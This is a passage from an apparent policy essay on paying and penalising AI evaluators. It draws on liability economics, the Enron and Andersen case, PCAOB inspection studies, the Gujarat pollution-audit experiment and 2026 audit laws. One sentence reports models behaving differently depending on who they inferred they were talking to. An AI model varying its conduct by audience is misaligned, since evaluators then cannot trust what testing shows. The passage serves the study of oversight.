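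Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example has only $300,000. A penalty of $680,000 then motivates less than $900 of extra work per case instead of $2,000, and raising the penalty to $10 million would not increase that amount.

Individual employees are even less able to pay for the losses they cause. In 1987, American regulators shut the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania after finding control-room operators asleep on duty. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* puts the cost of replacement power at about $14 million a month, or roughly $460,000 a day. Few operators could have repaid the cost of even one day.

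The usual answer is to require insurance. Few judgment-proof parties would buy it voluntarily, because most of the premium covers losses they would never have had to bear. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) illustrates the effect of a requirement with a person who has $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, he expects to pay only $1,000. With $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of $5,000, which may make him reconsider the activity. If the insurer can see how careful he is, it will also charge him less for taking more care. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point then saves him $500 in premiums, compared with an expected saving of $100 without insurance.

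If the insurer can't see how careful an overseer is, insurance weakens the overseer's incentive to take care, because the premium is the same either way and the insurer pays for the accident. In Shavell's 1986 model, people take no care at all when they are fully insured and the insurer can't observe them. In AI evaluation, an insurer could probably observe some of the care an evaluator takes. It can confirm that the evaluator ran an agreed set of tests and kept the logs, but it can't easily tell whether a tester followed up on an odd result unless it becomes an overseer itself.

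Shavell finds that requiring overseers to have a minimum amount of their own money may be better when their care is hard to observe. A bond has much the same effect and keeps the money available to pay penalties. But such requirements shut out small, competent firms. Shavell describes a chemical plant whose accidents cost $100,000 on average but could cost several million. A $2 million minimum would exclude owners who could comfortably cover the average cost. Many small non-profit evaluators would also struggle to meet such a requirement.

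Courts may also refuse to enforce a large penalty, even when the overseer has agreed to it and can pay. A client who can prove only half of all failures must collect twice its loss for each proven failure to break even. American courts generally limit agreed damages to compensation, while English courts have since 2015 allowed more if the clause protects a legitimate interest. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models how courts might treat penalties that guarantee a working human fallback behind an AI system. In the model, a compensation-only rule can sustain itself because it prevents firms from pledging enough to prove that their human fallback is real, so courts never see an interest worth protecting.

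Bauer also calculates that a long enough withdrawal of insurance could push English law into this state, and that it might stay there after insurers returned. Bauer models the generative AI exclusions that insurers introduced in January 2026 as a shock of this kind. These results depend on assumed values, and Bauer knows of no court that has recognised such an interest. Bauer declares a business interest as founder and managing director of a compliance advisory firm and publisher of a book for practitioners that draws on this work.

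### Overseers who block too much

An overseer who is penalised for missed failures but not for false alarms will raise too many alarms. Suppose a reviewer who approves a release has a 1% chance of a $200,000 penalty, for an expected loss of $2,000. Blocking the release would cost the developer $50,000 and the reviewer nothing, so the reviewer will block it even if the expected harm to the public from releasing it is only $10,000. A less drastic response is to order more tests and write more memos, mainly to have something to show an investigator later.

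The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In 1996, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that when American states limited doctors' liability, spending on elderly patients with serious heart disease fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Some of the earlier treatment had apparently done more to protect doctors from lawsuits than to help patients. Doctors treat people rather than check other people's work, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI overseers, but overseers who face penalties have a similar motive to protect themselves.

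The natural remedy is a standard of care, under which overseers are penalised only if their work fell short of what a competent overseer would have done. Lawyers call this a negligence rule. The reviewer above could then run the expected tests, approve the release and face no penalty if it later went wrong.

Shavell's 1986 analysis gives another reason to prefer this rule. Careful work removes the threat of liability entirely rather than just reducing it, so it appeals even to overseers with limited assets. In one example, an error is present 2% of the time, skimming catches a quarter of errors, and careful work catches three-quarters. Careful work costs an extra $2,000, and every miss is traced immediately.

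| Rule | Chance of paying after skimming | Chance of paying after careful work | Assets needed to motivate care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay for every miss | 1.5% | 0.5% | $200,000 |
| Pay only if careless | 1.5% | 0% | $133,000 |

The advantage depends on how courts handle causation. If the victim must show that careful work would have caught the error, an overseer who skimmed does not pay for errors that careful work would also have missed. The chance of paying after skimming then falls to 1%, and the assets needed rise back to $200,000.

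A more serious problem is that a standard of care removes much of the motive to look for faults that made penalties attractive. If the standard is a list of recognised tests, an overseer who completes the list has no further reason to look for faults that nobody has thought of. A vaguer standard, such as "what a reasonable evaluator would have done", preserves some of that motive. But a court that applies it in 2031 to a test from 2026 will already know what went wrong, and the missing check may look obvious. Overseers who expect this will go back to protecting themselves with paperwork. Principals probably have to accept either some needless caution or some neglect of unfamiliar risks.

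### The person nearest the machine

Blame can also fall on whoever was closest to the failure, even if that person could do little about its causes. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Parliament Magazine describes her as the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes, and it alerted the operator behind the wheel only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

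The operator had been looking at her phone, which the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 was the probable cause of the crash. The board also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of protection against the complacency that sets in when a machine usually works. By then, prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against the company, which had settled with Herzberg's relatives for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of her death. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

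The operator could have put her phone away. But Uber had decided to put one person in each car instead of two, and to have that person watch a machine that rarely needed help. The threat of prosecution can do little to stop attention fading over a long shift, and it can't give people judgement they lack. The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which participants did not learn to disregard an algorithm's bad recommendations, even after an explanation of how it worked and several rounds of practice. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians who examined knee scans with the help of AI, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of their errors.

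Organisations could be held liable instead of individual overseers, since they have more money and decide how oversight works. Shavell supports this where the organisation has assets at stake and can control what the individual does. An employer that has to pay for failures has a reason to add a second reviewer, shorten shifts or redesign the alerts.

It is less clear which organisation should be penalised. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the EU's AI Act splits the responsibility. The developer must make overseers aware of automation bias, but the bias arises at the company that uses the system, which must choose competent people to oversee it. Laux and Ruschemeier want both organisations held accountable, but they warn that automation bias is hard to prove, because for many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased overseer would have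 concluded.

Organisational liability also leaves the employer with the original problem of getting reviewers to work carefully, though the employer is better placed than a court to watch them from day to day.

### What happened to auditors

Financial auditors are probably the closest parallel to AI evaluators. They are usually paid by the company whose accounts they check, and a bad audit may not come to light for years. Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's five largest audit firms, went out of business, the heaviest penalty an auditor can suffer.

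The audit firm Arthur Andersen's earlier penalties were late and small. In June 2001, it agreed to pay $7 million over its mid-1990s audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company. In 2000 alone, it had earned about $52 million from one client, the energy company Enron. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of misleading accounts. Andersen staff had shredded many Enron documents while investigators were looking into the company. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because of faulty jury instructions, but not until 2005, which was too late to save the firm.

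The threat of ruin didn't prevent Andersen's bad audits of Enron, although one case can't show how many other bad audits such threats prevented. Overseers often hold the best evidence of their own mistakes, and the shredding at Andersen is a warning that a heavy penalty gives them a reason to destroy it, which lowers the chance of tracing a missed failure. AI evaluators keep the test logs that would show what they skipped, so a principal who relies on penalties should have copies stored elsewhere.

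When Andersen collapsed, thousands of employees who had never worked on Enron also lost their jobs, and only four large audit firms remained. Ruining another would leave three, so a regulator's threat to do so has become less believable. AI evaluation also has few established firms.

After the scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspectors re-examine samples of auditors' work. Audit firms had previously reviewed one another. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) tested whether investors trusted company accounts more once the inspections began. It measured how strongly share prices moved when a company announced unexpected profits or losses, on the theory that investors react more to numbers they believe.

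Gipper and colleagues could separate the effect of inspections from that of other reforms because inspections began at different times for different auditors. They first compared clients of the large American auditors with foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors were outside the initial inspections. They then looked only at small American auditors, whose first inspections were spread over three years. In both comparisons, share prices responded significantly more strongly to earnings news after inspections began, mainly among profitable companies. The increase was not concentrated among Andersen's former clients. The researchers caution that they did not weigh these benefits against the costs of inspection. Two of the three had paid or advisory roles at the PCAOB.

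Investors' trust is only an indirect sign of better audits. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) examines the auditors' own work. Some foreign governments barred American inspectors from examining their auditors, even when the auditors' clients sold shares in the United States. Auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' controls than auditors closed to it. Their clients also manipulated reported earnings less. The two groups had shown no observable difference before inspections began. But governments didn't decide at random whether to allow inspections, so other differences between the countries may have contributed.

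*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* compares how often inspectors criticised different audit firms in different years. After more criticism, auditors issued more negative opinions on clients' controls, including to clients whose accounts contained errors at the time. This is some evidence that many of the extra warnings were deserved, and that auditors had not simply become defensive.

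These studies favour inspecting overseers, which is different from punishing them after a disaster. PCAOB inspectors look for careless work without waiting for a client to collapse. In the formula, inspections raise a and shorten the wait, so a moderate sanction can work. None of the studies isolates the effect of a late penalty.

### European law in late 2026

The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made it easier for victims to sue a company that failed to monitor an AI system as instructed. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. According to Bauer, the European Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and nothing has replaced it.

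A new Product Liability Directive is going ahead, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products, including software and AI systems, that reach the market after that date. People who suffer injury, damage to property or loss of private data can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. Bauer notes that courts may also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, where technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

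The time limits allow for many late failures. Victims can sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. Substantially modifying the product restarts the ten years.

This directive makes manufacturers liable and, in some situations, importers, distributors and other sellers, but not an outside evaluator that only tested the product. It may still affect evaluators indirectly, since a developer that expects to pay for defects has more reason to want an honest test and may write a penalty for careless work into the evaluator's contract.

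The AI Act covers one group of evaluators, the "notified bodies", which are mostly private firms that certify some high-risk systems before sale. It requires them to carry liability insurance unless the state assumes their liability, and it allows fines on them of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Whether victims can sue a certifier depends mainly on national law.

Experience with medical devices suggests that the answers will vary. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved the quality controls of PIP, a French maker of breast implants. In 2010, French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices themselves, but had to act on signs of trouble. It left the conditions for compensation to national courts. Germany's highest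 civil court then rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland, while French courts held the firm liable to other women with PIP implants.

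## Paying overseers a fixed fee from an independent source

PIP had chosen TÜV Rheinland and paid its fees, as European rules on medical devices allow. Bounties and penalties are meant to outweigh the influence of such a relationship, but they leave it in place. Independent payment ends it by having someone other than the company choose the overseer and pay a fee fixed in advance, so the overseer earns the same for a damning report as for a clean one.

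A fixed fee from an independent source helps most with faults the overseer already knows about. Suppose an evaluator earns $300,000 a year from an AI developer and thinks a critical report would raise the chance of losing next year's contract by 50 percentage points. Reporting a fault then costs the evaluator $150,000 on average. If people trace half of all hidden faults and take five years to do it, a penalty for hiding one must exceed $500,000 to outweigh that loss. An evaluator who works for a public fund whose managers want the truth loses no money by reporting the fault, so even a mild preference for honesty is enough reason to report it, even if the failure would never surface.

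A fixed fee also avoids some side effects of the other schemes. The evaluator gains nothing by exaggerating faults or blocking a safe release, and the principal doesn't have to decide in advance which faults deserve a bounty. American federal judges work on roughly these terms. Congress can't cut their pay while they are in office, and the parties to a case don't pay them.

An evaluator on a fixed fee has no financial reason to hide faults, but also none to look for them, because the fee is the same whether they are careful or idle.

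### A job worth keeping

Economists answer this objection by proposing that the principal pay overseers more than they could earn elsewhere and dismiss any it catches being careless. A careless overseer then risks losing the extra pay for every remaining year in the job. Unlike a bond, this "wage premium" requires no money from the overseer at the start, so it suits individuals and small firms.

The premium depends heavily on when mistakes come to light. Suppose an evaluator expects to stay another ten years and, as in the earlier examples, discounts future money by 10% a year. Careful work again costs $2,000 per case and prevents a miss in one case in a hundred. The table shows how much extra pay per year makes careful work worthwhile.

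| When a miss surfaces | Share of misses traced | Extra pay needed per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At once | All | $34,000 |
| After 5 years | All | $92,000 |
| After 5 years | Half | $184,000 |
| After 10 years | Any | No amount is enough |

A five-year wait raises the necessary fine by about 70% but the necessary premium by about 170%. By the time the miss surfaces, the evaluator has collected half of the extra pay, and dismissal doesn't recover it. After ten years the evaluator has left and has no extra pay left to lose. People in a young industry probably change jobs sooner than that, so for many of them even a five-year wait would be too long.

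The premium therefore needs some form of early supervision. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) attributes this point to Becker and Stigler, who argued that higher wages make officials less corrupt if somebody supervises them. It also cites Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

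### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on independent payment is an experiment Duflo and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. Under the normal rules, each plant hires and pays its own auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler fumes, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

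The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the system had strong formal safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Plants under the normal rules paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

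The experiment covered all 473 plants that were due for private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. For 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
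- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

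The fee was independent of the plant in both years, but strictly fixed only in the first. That year, auditors knew about the back-checks, but the scheme set no penalty for doing badly in them.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings, without warning the auditors, at a sample of plants under the old rules. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' readings from the same plants at about the same time.

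| Share of readings | Old rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airborne particles just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles just below the legal limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, while 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. Auditors seem to have written down figures that would satisfy the regulator without attracting attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the first two rows of the table suggest some auditors were still making up numbers.

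Differences in skill or character are unlikely to explain the result, although better auditors might have volunteered for the better-paid work. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the same firm's reports under each. A given firm was more honest under the new rules, when it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit.

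About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the gap. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the average reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

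Most of the improvement came from plants far above the pollution limits, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten. AI developers will have less reason to respond to honest reports if no regulator can act on them.

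### Which part of the scheme worked

The experiment can't show how much an independent fixed fee achieves by itself. Each plant under the new rules got the whole package, because the sample was too small to test the parts separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. If the principal only raised the fee, a plant could still bribe its auditor. If the principal only added back-checks, plants could still choose their auditors, so a reputation for leniency would still win business. Random assignment would also fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

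The accuracy bonus started a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. When it began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old rules. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else may have changed at the turn of the year. The back-checks also seem to have had a separate effect. When the colleges began to back-check plants under the old rules, auditors who had just been back-checked became more accurate at those plants. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

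The experiment provides little evidence about the wage premium. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the average under the old rules, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more. On those averages, an honest auditor in the first year made less profit than under the old rules and had no premium to lose. In the second year, the bonus left the most accurate auditors slightly better off than under the old rules, but it wasn't enough by itself to make honest work more profitable than skipping it. An auditor who skipped the work saved about 26,000 rupees and lost at most 17,500, the difference between the highest and lowest fees. Auditors probably also feared other consequences, such as losing their certification if the back-checks exposed them.

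The central pool was also not fully realistic, because the researchers raised the money for the study and the polluting plants paid nothing into it. A permanent scheme would probably have to charge the plants, which might then lobby over how the pool's money is spent.

### Back-checks when errors are rare

In Gujarat, a second measurement ten days later, called a back-check, was enough to judge an auditor without waiting for people to fall ill. Violations were also common. At plants under the old rules, 44% of back-check readings were over the limit, so an auditor who always reported compliance was likely to be caught at the first back-check.

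Serious AI errors are much rarer, so back-checks of this kind are weaker. If somebody re-tests a random 20% of the cases handled by the evaluator in the wage-premium example, the chance that a skimmed case will lead to an embarrassing discovery is 20% × 1%, or one in 500. That motivates careful work only if the evaluator has $1 million at stake.

The sum is far smaller if the second inspector can tell from stored records that the evaluator skipped the work, whether or not there was an error to find. The chance of being caught is then the full 20%, so $10,000 at stake is enough. Many evaluation firms would lose more than that if a fund stopped hiring them. A fixed fee could therefore motivate careful work without large bonuses or fines, as long as someone regularly reads the records and careless firms lose future work.

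This assumes that people agree on what the evaluator should have done. The colleges in Gujarat took the same measurements as the auditors, at the same outlets and with the same technology. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no comparable standard exists for AI audits. Two honest evaluators may also get different results from the same model. Krywko describes an experiment by Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, in which models behaved differently depending on who they inferred they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but they mean that a mismatch between two evaluations doesn't prove either evaluator was careless.

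### What American law requires of AI auditors

California's 2025 transparency law, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU's AI Act generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. Illinois goes further and requires independent verification (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), after it passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5.

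The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers of the most advanced models if they earned more than $500 million in the previous year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), such a developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. A summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft says the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The developer can presumably still pay the audit fee, since it hires the auditor. Within 30 days, a summary and a redacted version of the report must be public, and the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General must receive them.

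According to Carahsoft, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework. An auditor could do this perfectly and still miss a dangerous flaw that the framework doesn't mention. If the model later caused harm, it would be hard to blame the auditor.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest developer covered, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue. According to the official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Act gives private citizens no new right to sue, and the summary mentions no separate penalty for an auditor who misses something. In Illinois, an auditor's main financial concern will probably be whether the developer hires it again.

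California took a different approach with SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, CIO Dive reports. The law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organisations". Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may accept payment from the company they assess "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result.

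That rule makes the fee fixed but not independent, because the company still decides whom to hire next year and can reward a lenient verifier with repeat business. Market rates don't guarantee good work either, since the market rate in Gujarat was too low to pay for honest measurements. SB 813 also doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier.

Earlier drafts of SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to hire a verifier. The first gave a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage if its AI system was certified at the time. A later draft replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence. This makes a certificate less valuable, which probably makes companies less eager to shop for a lenient verifier, but also less willing to pay for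 any verifier.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending a verifier or ending its designation. These must consider failures to follow standards, misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and conduct that casts doubt on the verifier's competence. The list doesn't include missing a failure, so a verifier that followed the standards would probably keep its designation after a disaster. The standard-of-care rule for penalties has the same strengths and weaknesses.

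The other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to a summary from CalMatters, auditors may not take a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. If auditors break the rules, the state can remove them from the registry and refer them to the Attorney General.

These safeguards resemble the ones that failed in Gujarat, where auditors also needed certification and could lose it. That threat had little effect until someone began repeating their measurements. SB 813 doesn't require anyone to recheck a sample of the verifiers' work, although the agency could add such a rule to its criteria before 2028.

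At the federal level, the only commitment is a voluntary accord that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord also calls for an independent committee of each company's board to oversee the findings and the response to them.

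Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them, but the criticism is fair. An evaluator that helped design a company's safety controls could apparently also assess them.

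### A shared fund for evaluators

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (July 2025), Koivula and Tlaie propose a scheme closer to Gujarat's. The leading AI companies would pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels the authors cite ($19 billion to $100 billion per company). They compare this with the audit fees that large American companies pay.

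An independent non-profit would run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. Assessors would need a record of testing AI systems and good security of their own, and they would have to rotate between companies after a set period. Under the plan, assessors could also report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

Assessors now have to please developers to get more work, but under the plan they would have to please the fund. If the fund stopped hiring careless assessors, a reputation for careful work would help an assessor get hired again. Koivula and Tlaie don't say how the fund would recognise careless work before a failure surfaces. They mention the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks each piece of work, but they don't propose anything as systematic as Gujarat's random back-checks.

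Money is the other weak point, because the contributions would be voluntary unless a law required them, and a company that disliked its assessments could stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to provide the initial funding, so the companies under assessment would have influence from the start. A tax or a compulsory licence fee would be safer, but a government that pays for the assessments may not welcome bad news either if it badly wants its AI companies to succeed.

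| Arrangement | Who selects the overseer | Who pays | What follows a missed failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Possible loss of certification, rarely a real threat |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Lower pay in the second year, and possible loss of certification |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | No separate penalty in the official summary |
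| California | The developer, if it wants one | The developer, regardless of the result | Possible loss of designation or registration, if the overseer broke the rules |
| White House accord | The developer | Not defined, presumably the developer | No legal penalty |
| Koivula and Tlaie | The fund | The fund, with the companies' money | Not specified |

### Why developers might need to choose

Letting developers choose their own evaluators has practical advantages, mainly in expertise, security and speed.

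Few people have the expertise to evaluate AI systems. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom has promoted laws on independent verification, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, said that people with the necessary skills will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. The Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. A developer knows which skills its model calls for, but an outside fund may not, and might send the wrong people.

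The shortage of qualified assessors is a serious problem for random assignment. In Gujarat, dozens of firms did much the same work, and more of them wanted to join the scheme than it could use. In AI, perhaps only one or two organisations can run a demanding biology test, and choosing randomly between two doesn't achieve much. Many assessors now live on donations, which Koivula and Tlaie describe as unpredictable and insufficient, so a fund that offered steady work might ease the shortage, though that would take years.

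Evaluators may see details of dangerous capabilities, or the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, so companies will want to vet anyone with that access. They also want control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised outside evaluators the right to publish their findings, but the company would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material. According to Krywko, Amodei ruled out redacting a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any right to redact at the outset defeats the purpose.

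A fund could meet most of the security concerns by vetting several evaluators before a model is ready. It could also let a developer object to a particular evaluator for stated reasons, but not choose its own.

The same preparation would help with speed, which matters to developers because they earn nothing from a model while it awaits evaluation. However, the present system is fast largely because evaluators get so little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release, but got only four and cut back the scope of its tests. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a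 public release.

A small evaluator that refuses such terms may lose the assignment to another. A fund that hired evaluators for the whole industry could insist on 20 days for everyone, if developers had no other way to get an assessment.

Even then, the developer would control access to the model. The evaluation non-profit METR accepts no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their models, but it has disclosed that this free use and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. A fund could pay for the computing, but evaluators would still depend on the developer's goodwill unless they had a legal right of access.

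## Giving overseers a stake in the long-run outcome

An overseer on a fixed fee can finish a check, collect the money and change jobs years before anyone discovers a missed failure. The obvious answer is to defer part of the pay. The principal could, for example, hold back part of the fee for ten years and release it only if the system has not failed by then. Unlike a wage premium, this money is still at stake after the overseer changes employers, and unlike a bond, it doesn't require the overseer to have savings.

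Deferred pay, like a penalty for missed failures, gives evaluators a reason to think about dangers that the listed tests don't cover. It also encourages them to press the developer to fix the problems the tests find.

### How long the pay should wait

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, work out the best time to pay someone whose work has consequences that appear gradually. Their examples include a credit rating, which is easier to judge as the loan ages, and a bank's risk management, which only a crisis really tests. In the model, a worker makes one hidden choice between careful and careless work. The employer then observes the results over time and can base each payment on everything seen so far.

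Waiting gives the principal better evidence, since it learns new things and forgets nothing. But the worker is more impatient than the principal, so a later payment has to be larger to motivate the same care. When the only evidence is whether a failure has surfaced, the 2019 version of *Only Time Will Tell* measures its value at time t as

I(t) = 1 − S(t | careless) ÷ S(t | careful)

where S is the chance that no failure has surfaced by then. This starts at zero and rises as careless work comes to light. The principal should keep waiting as long as I(t) grows by a larger percentage each year than the cost of the worker's impatience.

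In the earlier condition for late penalties, waiting raises a, the share of misses that people have traced, and lowers d, the weight the overseer gives to the money. Suppose again that careful work costs $2,000 and prevents a miss in one case in a hundred, and that the overseer discounts future money by 10% a year. Each year, 20% of the missed flaws still hidden come to light. To keep things simple, the principal doesn't mind whether it pays now or later.

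| Bonus paid after | Missed flaws that have surfaced | Value of $1 to the overseer today | Smallest bonus that motivates care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 20% | $0.90 | $1.11 million |
| 3 years | 49% | $0.73 | $562,000 |
| 5 years | 67% | $0.59 | $504,000 |
| 7 years | 79% | $0.48 | $529,000 |
| 10 years | 89% | $0.35 | $643,000 |
| 15 years | 96% | $0.21 | $1.01 million |

The best time to pay the bonus is year five. Between the fourth and fifth years, the share of flaws that have surfaced grows by 14%, while the bonus has to grow by only 11% to keep its value to the overseer. The following year, the share grows by less than 10%, which is too little to justify the larger bonus that another year's delay would require.

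Pay should therefore not always be delayed for as long as failures take to surface. In the table, flaws take five years to surface on average. If they took ten, the best payment date would move only to about year seven, and the smallest bonus would rise to about $800,000.

These sums are huge for $2,000 worth of work because a clean record is weak evidence of careful work when failures are rare. A careless overseer who misses a flaw in 1.5% of cases still has a clean record after five years 99% of the time. As with a bond, though, one deferred sum can cover many checks.

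The principal can pay sooner if the overseer has good job offers elsewhere. It has to match those offers anyway, and with that much money at stake it can rely on weaker evidence. Sometimes the cheapest contract has two payments, an early one that makes the job attractive and a late one that makes the overseer careful. The case with good outside offers is probably more relevant to AI evaluators, since many of them could work for developers instead. Better monitoring also shortens the best delay before payment, because the overseer then has less to gain from being careless.

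Hoffmann and colleagues assume that the principal knows how quickly failures tend to surface and that it will keep its promise to pay. The first assumption is doubtful in AI, where few systems have been in use for long. The second is safer if a neutral trustee holds the money, as with a bond.

### A share of profits or a share of losses

Some AI evaluators already have a long-term stake because they own shares in AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie count such shares, or a bonus tied to an AI company's financial results, as a conflict of interest. They expect this conflict to be common because some evaluators come from AI companies and usually can't sell their shares for some time.

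Being unable to sell their shares should make overseers think about the long run, but shareholders bear only part of the harm their company can do. Suppose a developer worth 1,000 is about to launch a product with a 98% chance of earning a profit of 100 and a 2% chance of causing harm of 10,000. The company can lose at most 1,000, so if the harm occurs, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the other 9,000.

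The launch is worth 98% × 100 − 2% × 1,000 = +78 to shareholders, but 98% × 100 − 2% × 10,000 = −102 to society as a whole. An overseer paid in shares will approve the launch, however long they have to hold the shares.

An overseer could instead hold a claim that pays out like a loan to the company. A lender gets the same repayment whether profits are good or excellent, but may lose everything if the company goes bankrupt. The table compares several holdings.

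| What the overseer holds | Value if launch is blocked | After a successful launch | After a disaster | Expected value of launching | Overseer's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
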